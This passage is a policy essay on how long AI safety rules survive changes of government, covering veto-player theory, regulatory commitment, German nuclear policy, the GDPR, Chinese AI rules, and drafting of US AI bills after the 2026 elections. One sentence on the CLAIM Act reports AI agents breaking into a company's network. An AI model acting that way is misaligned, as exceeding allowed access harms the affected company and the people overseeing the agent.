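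If an election moves the middle player from 5 to 9, two of the three players now want a much stricter rule. The player at 2 still refuses to go above 3, so the rule stays the same. But if the player at 8 wins sole control of the government, the rule moves to 8.

The player at 5 made no difference in this example, because it would accept any change that the players at 2 and 8 both accepted. Tsebelis calls this absorption, and it means that counting veto players can mislead. The distance between the most opposed players matters more. If the player at 2 lost its veto, the other two could agree on anything between 3 and 7, even though the country would still have two veto players.

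A party that governs alone can make large changes that many distant veto players would rule out, but it may be content with the rule it inherited. Tsebelis compared laws on working time and working conditions across parliamentary democracies and found that countries with few veto players passed significant laws more often. Countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, but most were minor.

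### The cost of stability

The barriers that protect a rule also block improvements to it. Suppose an accident persuades the players at 5 and 8 that the testing rule should be at 7 or above, but does not persuade the player at 2. The rule stays at 3, however good the evidence is.

The same problem affects new safeguards. If the country had no rule at all, the player at 2 would accept nothing stricter than 4. Once the rule was between 2 and 4, that player would block any further increase. The most reluctant veto player therefore limits how strict a new safeguard can be, and the country can't easily tighten it later.

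Tsebelis argues that a country benefits from stability when its policy is worth keeping, and from being able to act quickly when its policy is bad or a shock upsets a good one. Supporters of AI safety rules may want both, so that they can keep existing testing and add new rules.

### Promises to telephone companies

*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) examines privatised telephone networks in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Once a telephone company has installed cables and exchanges, which it can't move or use for anything else, the government can win votes by forcing prices below what the company needs to recover its costs. Companies may not build networks because they foresee this.

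Levy and Spiller found that many kinds of regulation could work, as long as something stopped officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, long-term investment didn't happen. Even countries with unpromising politics could make credible commitments, but sometimes only by adopting inflexible rules. In some countries, public ownership was the only workable option.

An earlier paper by Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, shows how governments tried to restrain themselves:

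- Jamaica gave its telephone company a detailed licence that severely limited the regulator's control over prices and investment. Courts that respect contracts can enforce a licence like this against the government.
- Chile wrote a detailed electricity law before selling its power companies, so investors could watch the law at work while the state still owned them.
- Argentina sold its telephone network while keeping wide discretion over how to regulate it, and only three outside investors wanted to buy.

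Spiller also warned that Jamaica's licence might prove politically unstable. It guaranteed the company a very high return and a long monopoly, and such generous terms could tempt a later government to renegotiate.

Britain is harder for veto-player theory to explain, since its governments usually consist of one party and no constitution protects companies from them. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) reports that investment in telephones nevertheless jumped after privatisation. It attributes this to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, which kept the government's promises credible when ministers and regulators changed.

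Contracts and courts may not protect AI safety rules as well. A telephone company will go to court if the government breaks a promise to it. A safety duty burdens a company, which therefore has no reason to sue when a new government drops it. Levy and Spiller's study is therefore good evidence that companies respond to credible promises, but weaker evidence that contracts and courts can protect rules companies dislike.

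### Henisz's measure of political constraints

Witold Henisz turned the number of veto players into an index that runs from 0, where a leader can change policy at will, towards 1. Henisz (2005), in *POLCON_2005 Codebook*, derives it from a model in which each veto player's ideal policy and the current policy fall at random points on a line. With one leader and one legislative chamber, there are six possible orders. In two of them the current policy lies between the two players, so they can't agree on any change, and each order scores 1. In the other four they agree on a direction, and each scores 1/2. The average is

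$$\frac{1 + 1 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

A second independent chamber raises the score only to 4/5, so each extra veto player adds less than the one before. Henisz then adjusts the score for party control. If the leader's party holds every seat in the legislature, the score falls to 0, because the legislature is no longer an independent check.

A 1999 draft of *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment* (Henisz, 2002) scores countries on how constrained their governments are. The average scores for 1990–98 were 0.59 for the United States, 0.38 for Germany, 0.32 for the United Kingdom and 0.00 for China. The draft also reports that countries with more constrained governments built infrastructure faster. A 0.25 rise in the score was associated with an extra 0.2 percentage points of annual growth in telephones per person and 0.4 points in electricity capacity.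 Over twenty years, that would amount to roughly 4% more telephones per person and 8% more generating capacity.

These effects are moderate, and the long historical data left out many other economic influences. *The Institutional Environment for Telecommunications Investment* (Henisz and Zelner, 2001) found a similar relationship across 147 countries between 1960 and 1994. Both studies measured investment, which depends on what companies expect. They did not measure how long any rule lasted.

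The index also has a serious limitation for anyone forecasting American policy. The 2005 codebook uses $F$ for the chance that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties. For a country with two chambers, it gives a score of

$$0.8 \times \bar{F} \quad \text{or} \quad 0.8 \times (1 - \bar{F}),$$

where $\bar{F}$ is the average for the two chambers. The left-hand formula applies when the leader's party controls both chambers, and the right-hand one when opponents control both. In a Congress split almost evenly between two parties, $\bar{F}$ is about 0.5, so both formulas give 0.4. By this measure, a president whose opponents narrowly control both chambers is hardly more constrained than one whose own party does. (The 0.59 in the 1999 draft must come from a different calculation.)

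The codebook also leaves out courts, state governments and the power to decide what comes to a vote. The Wharton School has since extended the data to 2020 (Wharton ESG Initiative, *The ESG Initiative presents an update to the POLCON dataset*), but a country's score is still the same whether an American rule is a statute or an executive order. For a particular rule, it is better to list the veto players directly.

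### Predictions for five kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Who must agree to change it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| US executive action | The president | Changes with the president, or whenever the president's views change |
| US statute | The House, the Senate and, ordinarily, the president | Survives most elections, but is hard to repair |
| Westminster statute | The governing party | Can change after any election, or after a change of leader |
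| EU law | The European Parliament and at least 15 of 27 national governments representing 65% of the population, normally on a proposal from the Commission | Survives most elections, and changes slowly |
| Chinese rule | The Communist Party leadership | Can change at any time, without an election |

### American and British technology rules

Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order fits the prediction for executive action. Net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally, followed the same pattern at an agency. The Federal Communications Commission adopted them in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. Each vote was three to two, with the president's party in the majority, and both reversals came after the presidency had changed parties. A federal appeals court struck down the 2024 rules in January 2025.

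Section 230, the statute that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, has been much steadier. Congress passed it in 1996 and significantly narrowed it only once in its first 25 years. Trump and Biden both called for its repeal in 2020, but the law's critics couldn't agree on a replacement because many Republicans think websites remove too much content and many Democrats think they remove too little. The law was in the same position as the rule at 3 in the example.

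Britain's identity cards show how quickly a Westminster government can end a policy. A Labour government passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office together in May 2010, repealed the act by December, and destroyed the register of cardholders. Their coalition had two veto players, but both opposed the cards, so the extra one did not slow the repeal.

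British data protection law is evidence that rules can last even when a government can easily change them. When Britain left the EU, it kept the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as national law. British ministers could then change it with a simple parliamentary majority, while changing the EU version still required broad agreement. Veto-player theory suggests that the two versions could soon have diverged. However, two reform bills introduced by Conservative ministers failed to pass, and the act that Labour passed in 2025 left most of the law intact.

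One reason is probably that companies in the EU can send personal data to Britain freely only while the Commission considers British protection adequate. The Commission could therefore make a large reduction in privacy protection expensive, but a count of Britain's veto players would not include it because it has no vote in Westminster.

### Germany's nuclear decisions

Germany usually has coalition governments, so major changes normally need at least two parties to agree. Even so, between 2002 and 2011 it twice changed the planned closing dates of its nuclear power stations.

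| Decision | Governing parties | Expected closure of the last reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Social Democrats and Greens | About 2022 |
| 2010 | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | Mid-2030s |
| 2011 | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | End of 2022 |

Veto-player theory explains events up to 2010 well. Germany's 2002 law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce. In 2005 the Christian Democrats returned to power under Angela Merkel. Many of them wanted to keep the reactors running longer, but their coalition partners, the Social Democrats, refused, so the law stayed unchanged for four years.

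After the 2009 election, Merkel formed a coalition with the Free Democrats, who also wanted later closure dates. With the Social Democrats out of government, the coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, might have blocked the extension, but the government argued that it didn't need the Bundesrat's consent.

Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power is harder to attribute to political turnover. On 11 March, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days, Merkel suspended the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. On 30 June, the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all the reactors by the end of 2022. The chancellor and the governing parties were the same as in 2010, but they now wanted a different policy.

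Nobody could therefore have predicted the reversal just from knowing the veto players. In the earlier example, if a disaster made all three players want a rule two points stricter, they would want 4, 7 and 10, and could agree on anything between 3 and 5. Fukushima similarly made nearly every party in Germany want stricter rules, although the government's reactor safety commission found that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima. Merkel's party also faced important state elections that month, so it may have been as worried about losing votes as about an accident.

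The reversals also cost the government money. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court ruled that power companies could claim compensation for investments they made because they trusted the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion to settle their claims over the phase-out.

Some of the policy was stable throughout, and elections and shocks changed the closing date much more than the principle of ending nuclear power. The 2010 extension kept the ban on new reactors, and its supporters still described nuclear power as temporary.

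### The EU's data protection law

The GDPR is the strongest evidence that EU technology law lasts. It replaced a 1995 directive that had similar principles, and it has applied since May 2018. No one seriously tried to loosen it until after two European elections and changes of government in most member states. Regulators also used it, as when Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

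The same barriers made the law slow to pass and to fix. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, and the Parliament and the member states adopted it more than four years later. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads many of the biggest cases, some of which took years. In 2023 the Commission proposed a law to speed up cross-border cases, but the EU didn't adopt it until late 2025.

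Rules on sending data to the United States have been much less stable, although they are part of the same body of law. The Commission approves these transfers through a decision that needs no vote in the European Parliament. The EU's highest court struck down one such decision in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, and the Commission adopted a third in 2023. Tsebelis expects courts to be more powerful where legislatures find it hard to change the law, because legislators can't easily overrule them. Companies can therefore face considerable uncertainty even under durable legislation.

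In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data and making it easier to train AI on such data. Judging by the GDPR's history, agreeing on these changes could take years. The GDPR also has legal support that the EU's AI Act lacks, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the protection of personal data. A repeal would face a court challenge as well as the usual votes. The GDPR's record therefore probably overstates how long the AI Act will last.

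### Continuity in China

Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, and no election has interrupted Chinese AI policy. His long tenure doesn't guarantee that the rules will last, because nobody outside the leadership can stop it from changing them. Tsebelis points out that when one person decides policy, it follows that person's preferences and then those of their successor.

China's plans for a general AI law have changed under the same leader, which made them an unreliable guide for companies. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Its 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only broader legislative work on the healthy development of AI.

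The narrower measures that China has actually issued look much steadier:

| Subject | In force since |
|---|---|
| Algorithms that recommend content | March 2022 |
| Realistic synthetic images, audio and video | January 2023 |
| Generative AI services for the public | August 2023 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 |

The government had not withdrawn any of these rules by the end of 2025. Each set mostly added to the last, and the later ones reused a register of algorithms set up under the first. The generative AI rules remained in force for years despite being titled "interim".

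China's draft rules changed more than its final ones. In April 2023 regulators proposed making companies ensure that AI-generated content was true and accurate. The final version, issued three months later, required companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted models that they don't offer to the public. Chinese regulators have also abandoned a draft entirely. In December 2023 they proposed limits on spending in online games. Shares in the largest games companies fell sharply, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website the next month.

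On this record, China's issued AI rules have lasted at least as well as American executive orders, while its plans have been less reliable. But most of the issued rules concern what the public sees online, where the leadership's interests have hardly changed, so their survival is weak evidence that China would keep a safety duty that began to slow its leading developers. The exemption for models not offered to the public also leaves out much of the testing and internal use that matters for frontier safety.

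The stability of China's AI rules also depends on the same leaders staying in power. A successor could keep Xi's rules or replace them all, and the few years of experience with them give almost no evidence of which is more likely.

### Where veto players are a poor guide

Who writes the proposal can matter as much as who can block it. In the country with no testing rule and veto players at 2, 5 and 8, all three players would prefer any rule below 4 to having none. If one player writes the proposal and the others can only accept or reject it, the player at 2 can get a rule at 2, while the player at 8 could get one just under 4, which is almost twice as strict, even though the veto players are the same.

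Tsebelis includes agenda-setting power in his theory, but applying this part of the theory requires knowing who controls the agenda and what they want. In the EU, the Commission normally controls it. The Commission reviewed the GDPR in 2020 and 2024 without proposing to loosen its main duties, then proposed loosening them in 2025. Someone watching only for a new majority in the Parliament would have missed this change in the Commission's position.

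Parties can also trade support across unrelated policies. Tsebelis leaves most such deals out of his analysis because almost any outcome becomes possible if parties can promise each other enough on other subjects. After Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, Germany kept its last three reactors running until April 2023, a few months past their deadline. The Greens and the Free Democrats disagreed about the extension, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute with a package that also included an energy-saving law and an earlier end to coal power in western Germany. Someone looking only at the parties' positions on nuclear power would have missed that bargain.

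Veto players protect a law less before it fully applies. The EU proposed and adopted the postponement of its high-risk AI duties in about eight months, while proposing and adopting the GDPR took more than four years. It also twice postponed its law against importing goods linked to deforestation, by a year each time, before companies had to comply. Parties that would refuse to repeal a law may agree to delay it, especially if the authorities aren't ready to enforce it.

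The GDPR began on schedule after a two-year wait, so delay isn't inevitable. But a forecaster should estimate the risk before a law's start date separately from the risk afterwards. For example, if a law has a 30% chance of being postponed before it starts and a 10% chance of being repealed in the five years after that, its chance of starting on time and lasting those five years is $0.7 \times 0.9$, or 63%.

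## Putting AI safety duties into statute

Veto players protect the text of an American statute, but the executive branch still has to enforce it. In April 2024 large majorities of both parties passed a law banning TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, and it took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he kept extending the order until a sale closed a year later. Congress never repealed the law, yet TikTok operated much as before for most of that year.

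The same could happen to an AI safety law. Opponents who lack the votes in Congress to repeal it might need only the president's support to stop it from working.

### Five ways around a statute

The simplest way is to withhold money. Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, so an office can lose its budget if lawmakers don't renew it. Current government funding runs out on 11 December, and Jones Walker list the technical staff at NIST and its AI centre among the things that coming funding bills could support or restrict. A president can also hold back money that Congress has approved. A 1974 law restricts this, but in August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to answer. The Supreme Court let him keep withholding $4 billion of it while a lawsuit over the money continued.

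A government can also leave posts empty. The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to open an investigation. Between September 2019 and December 2020, it had four members for only about a month.

Officials can decline to enforce a law even when they have the staff. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, unless the statute gives the agency guidelines to follow.

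Waivers, which Congress itself authorizes, can have the same effect. In 1995 Congress required the US embassy in Israel to open in Jerusalem by May 1999, but it let the president suspend the penalty for missing that deadline on national security grounds, six months at a time. Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama renewed the suspension every time, and the embassy did not open until 2018. If an AI law allowed waivers for models "important to national security", they could easily cover every frontier model.

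Finally, an agency can change how it interprets the law. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, with only two of its five seats filled, announced that it would stop pursuing companies for practices that unintentionally disadvantage one group. Jones Walker notes that the main employment discrimination statutes haven't changed and that employers must still obey them.

### Drafting choices that narrow these routes

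**Mandatory wording.** If a law says the Commerce Department "may" test frontier models, a hostile secretary can lawfully test none. If it says "shall", someone may be able to ask a court to order the tests, but only if the duty is specific. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel a discrete action the law requires, but can't supervise an agency's general performance. A duty to test each covered model within 30 days of receiving it would probably qualify, but a duty to promote safe AI would not. Even then, a court can order a test more easily than it can ensure the test is done well.

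Agencies often miss statutory deadlines, and courts often respond by allowing more time. A deadline works better when missing it automatically triggers a consequence. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and provided that a ban on burying untreated waste would start if the agency was late. This gave industry a reason to want the standards finished. An AI law could similarly bar the release of unaudited frontier models if the Commerce Department had issued no testing standards after a year. But if Congress won't tolerate the consequence, it will postpone the deadline, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI systems.

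**Dedicated funding.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so it doesn't depend on annual votes in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director requested no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. Republicans did this through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A law's funding can therefore be easier to change than its duties.

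If a statute requires companies to publish their safety plans and incident reports themselves, officials can't withhold the information. But publication doesn't oblige anyone to act, and companies can write vaguely. Some details, such as how to defeat a safeguard, are also too dangerous to publish. Congress can collect information without a new law. National Law Review reports that senior House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, though the next majority could drop the request.

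**Rights to sue.** Giving states or private parties a right to sue is the most direct remedy for non-enforcement, because they can enforce the law without the president's help. But federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) held that Congress can't remove this requirement by creating a right to sue. Someone exposed to a small chance of catastrophe from an untested model may be unable to sue until the harm occurs.

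An AI law can impose duties on companies directly by defining the models it covers and setting a start date, without waiting for an agency to write rules. Congress took a similar approach to hazardous air pollutants. In 1970 it told the EPA to identify and regulate them, but the agency had regulated only seven by 1990, so Congress listed 189 in the law itself. Commerce's quarterly reporting rule for AI developers failed in January 2025 because Commerce had not yet finalized it. Under the Congressional Review Act, simple majorities in Congress can also cancel a recently finalized rule with the president's signature, as they did with 16 rules in 2017 and 2018. However, details written into a statute go out of date, and only Congress can then correct them unless the law provides another way.

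The TikTok case suggests that legislators could also give later governments a long period in which to punish past violations. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for more than three weeks after Trump's order, although he had said they wouldn't be penalised. The law allowed fines of up to $5,000 per user, and the government normally has five years to seek civil penalties. The companies restored the app after the attorney general gave them written assurances.

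In the earlier model of compliance, a company compared a 20 million dollar cost of complying with a possible fine of 60 million. Suppose the present government will certainly not enforce the rule, but there is a 50% chance that its successor will fine the company for what it does now. The expected fine is 30 million dollars, so the company complies. If the government's power to fine expired before the next inauguration, the expected fine would be zero. A written promise like the attorney general's could also weaken the deterrent, because a successor might not be able to go back on it.

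### Court review after *Loper Bright*

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, under a doctrine called Chevron deference. A new administration could therefore replace one reasonable reading with another. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

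*Loper Bright* gives an AI safety law some protection from hostile reinterpretation, but it also makes it harder for a supportive agency to extend the law to new dangers. If the law covered models with "dangerous capabilities", the Commerce Department could not count on a court's deference whether it limited the phrase to cyberattacks or expanded it to include a newly discovered danger. In January 2025, an appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* when it struck down the regulator's net neutrality rules.

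The decision probably restrains strict regulators more than lax ones. When a strict reading of the law costs companies money, they have a clear injury to sue over and good lawyers. Few people could show the injury needed to challenge a lax reading, which exposes the public to a risk that may never materialise.

*Loper Bright* still allows Congress to explicitly give an agency discretion to define a term or set a threshold, but the next administration inherits that discretion. One compromise is to set minimum requirements in the statute and let the agency add to them but not weaken them.

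### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats did better in the 3 November 2026 elections than the first counts suggested. They will have 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026), and two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December (ABC News, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount*, 2026). In the Senate, they will have a majority of 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

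| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 (9%) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 173 (17%) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 (25%) |

These figures assume that every member votes and no Democrat defects. If Democrats won both runoffs, the number of extra House votes they would need to override a veto would fall to 28. An override would still be harder in the Senate, because a quarter of its Republicans would have to vote against their own president. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defence bill.

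If a law passed in early 2027, the Trump administration, which has opposed binding safety rules, would also oversee it for almost two years. Its officials would write any regulations, fill the posts and decide whether to enforce the law. The drafting would therefore matter from the first day, well before another change of president.

### The main proposals

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan as a co-sponsor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. The bill covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order (*Section-by-Section Summary*, Rep. Trahan's office,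 2026). A numerical threshold is hard to reinterpret, but it misses dangerous models trained with less compute.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". A secretary who disliked this power could choose never to use it.

The audits may have a similar weakness. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, under a June draft that preceded the bill, the testing centre at NIST would have certified the auditors. If the centre certified nobody, the audits couldn't begin. The bill could avoid this by accepting auditors with another recognised accreditation until the centre made its decisions. The draft did set deadlines for companies, which would have had to report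 serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Democratic Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Under a secretary who opposed the law, that power could go unused while companies remained bound by their duty, although someone would still have to check that the switch worked.

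Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a six-principle AI framework. According to National Law Review, it calls for enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. A president could use control of NIST to delay the standards, so the audit and reporting requirements would last longer if they didn't depend on those standards.

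Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would instead let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. It would probably apply when an AI agent breaks into a company's network, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

Congress has not formally authorised the federal testing centre. The June draft would have done so, and would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre in the financial years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the centre's recent budget, but a later spending bill would have had to provide the money. The centre's guidelines would have remained voluntary. Putting the centre into statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing it, but not from leaving it without a permanent head.

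The scores below rest on summaries of the proposals, so a feature marked "unclear" may still appear in a bill's text.

| Proposal | Mandatory | Deadlines | Dedicated funding | Public reporting | Right to sue | Works without further agency action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | For companies; emergency orders optional | In the June draft | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Mostly; audits may need certified auditors |
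| AI Kill Switch Act | For companies; shutdown orders optional | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |
| Cantwell's framework | Yes | "Promptly" for incidents | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly; standards need NIST |
| CLAIM Act draft | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Through court records | Yes | Yes |
| Codifying the testing centre | For the centre only | Unclear | Authorised, not guaranteed | Unclear | Unclear | No |

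The CLAIM Act draft would be the hardest for a president to neutralise, but it would work only after someone has been harmed. It would also be a weak deterrent to the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. The FRONTIER Act would intervene earlier but rely more on officials. Congress could combine their strengths by letting states sue over breaches of the FRONTIER Act's duties.

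### An early law or gridlock

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He argued that Democrats would need only four Republican votes in the Senate, and that Republicans would be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat. Political groups funded by the AI industry had also done badly, while those campaigning for safety had done well. He thought AI companies would soften their opposition as they prepared for a possible Democratic president after 2028, and that Trump might then sign a bill he would once have rejected.

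Some Republicans showed signs of interest before the vote. In September, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. That month, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

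National Law Review considers gridlock a real possibility. Besides the veto and the filibuster, it points to Democrats' disagreements over licensing, liability and taxation, and to the 2028 campaign, which will soon draw attention away from legislation. Congress's recent record supports this view. Eleven bills carrying most of the June package cleared a House committee in July, but Saxena found none had reached the floor by mid-September. Jones Walker expects narrower measures to do better, especially security standards for AI agents, because they build on familiar ideas such as access controls and activity logs.

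Strengthening a bill may also lose it Republican votes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, a Republican, hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The two forecasts differ most over Trump. He threatened vetoes before the election, but on 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare (The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026)). He also said in an interview that he was open to good ideas (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026)). In an invented example, a bill has a 60% chance of getting 60 senators, and Trump would then have a 30% chance of signing it. Ignoring overrides, its chance of becoming law is 18%. If his chance of signing is 70%, the bill's chance is 42%.

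A narrow law attached to a defence or spending bill therefore looks more likely than a separate law requiring government approval of models. Trump would probably find it easiest to accept the duties in the White House Accord he signed in September, such as outside audits and oversight by independent directors. In return for his signature, his officials may want waivers and discretion over enforcement, which would make the law easier to neutralise. Democrats could give up the emergency powers, which this administration might never use, and keep the duties that bind companies directly. A later government would then have to ask Congress for the power to halt a dangerous model.

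## Protecting a regulator from a change of government

The FRONTIER Act would give the power to halt a dangerous model to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Supporters of AI regulation used to favor a more independent regulator. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an "independent oversight body" license advanced models. Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress, according to Wilf-Townsend's *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026).

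An independent agency is a public body whose leaders the government cannot legally dismiss at will. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down this protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its reasoning leaves Congress very little room to create an independent AI regulator.

### The evidence from central banks

The standard argument for making a regulator independent comes from central banking. A government facing an election gains from low interest rates, which create jobs for a while and raise prices later. Workers and companies foresee this, so workers demand higher wages and companies raise prices in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. This is an example of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, and one solution is to give control of interest rates to officials who don't face voters.

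In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers ranked 16 rich countries by the independence of their central banks and compared their inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and averaged about 3% a year. Spain and New Zealand, near the bottom of the ranking, averaged about 8%. The countries with independent banks grew just as fast as the others, so keeping inflation low did not seem to slow growth.

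Economists still dispute what caused the difference. Adam Posen argued that a powerful financial industry that dislikes inflation can produce both an independent bank and low inflation, in which case the bank's legal status does little by itself. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti extended the comparison to 72 countries. They found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better. A 2010 review by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan found that published studies exaggerated the effect of independence, but some of it remained after they corrected for this.

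The result for developing countries matters most for AI because it separates formal independence from independence in practice. Cukierman and Webb later measured how often central bank governors left office within six months of a political change. The same measure would be a good test of an AI regulator's independence in practice.

A central bank's performance is also easier to check than an AI regulator's. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so anyone can see whether the bank is failing. An AI regulator could go ten years without a catastrophe because it was competent, because it was lucky, or because the danger was never large. Independence would therefore protect poor performance more easily at an AI regulator than at a central bank.

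### Five tools and how fast they give way

| Tool | How it slows a new government | Position in the US since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Few seats fall vacant at once | Lawful, but the president can end most terms early |
| Limits on dismissal | The government has to prove misconduct or neglect | Unconstitutional for agency heads with executive power, except at the Federal Reserve |
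| Party balance | One party can't hold every seat | Easy to evade by firing the other party's members |
| Separate funding | The government can't threaten the annual budget | Unaffected by the ruling |
| Expert appointment rules | Nominees need relevant qualifications | Unaffected, but a president can choose an expert who agrees with him |

Most of the other protections depend on the limit on dismissal. The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, so one falls vacant every 1.4 years on average. A new president who can't fire anyone needs three vacancies to appoint a majority, which takes between 2.8 and 4.2 years if everyone serves a full term. The Federal Reserve Board has seven members with staggered 14-year terms (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). One seat opens every two years, so a president needs six to eight years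 to appoint four members. A president who can fire members at will can get a majority on either board as soon as the Senate confirms replacements, or immediately by leaving the opponents' seats empty.

Custom can also give regulators some protection from dismissal. The laws governing the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission contain no explicit limit on dismissing their members, yet presidents had generally treated them as protected. But custom is the easiest protection to lose, because a president can abandon it without changing any law.

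### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

President Herbert Hoover appointed William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, to a second term on the FTC. Franklin Roosevelt fired him two years into that seven-year term. By law, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had given no such reason. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

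In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. Nine years earlier it had held that presidents may fire executive officers freely, but it decided that this rule did not cover FTC commissioners. The Court reasoned that the commission exercised "no part of the executive power" because it helped Congress by filling in the details of laws and helped the courts by judging cases. Congress later created dozens of agencies on this model.

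*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) began the same way as *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who can be responsible for his subordinates only if he can remove them, as the first Congress accepted in 1789. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. Roberts reasoned that all of this is executive work, so the commissioners are the president's subordinates. He added that insulating an agency from the president doesn't free it from politics, because influence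 over it tends to pass to Congress.

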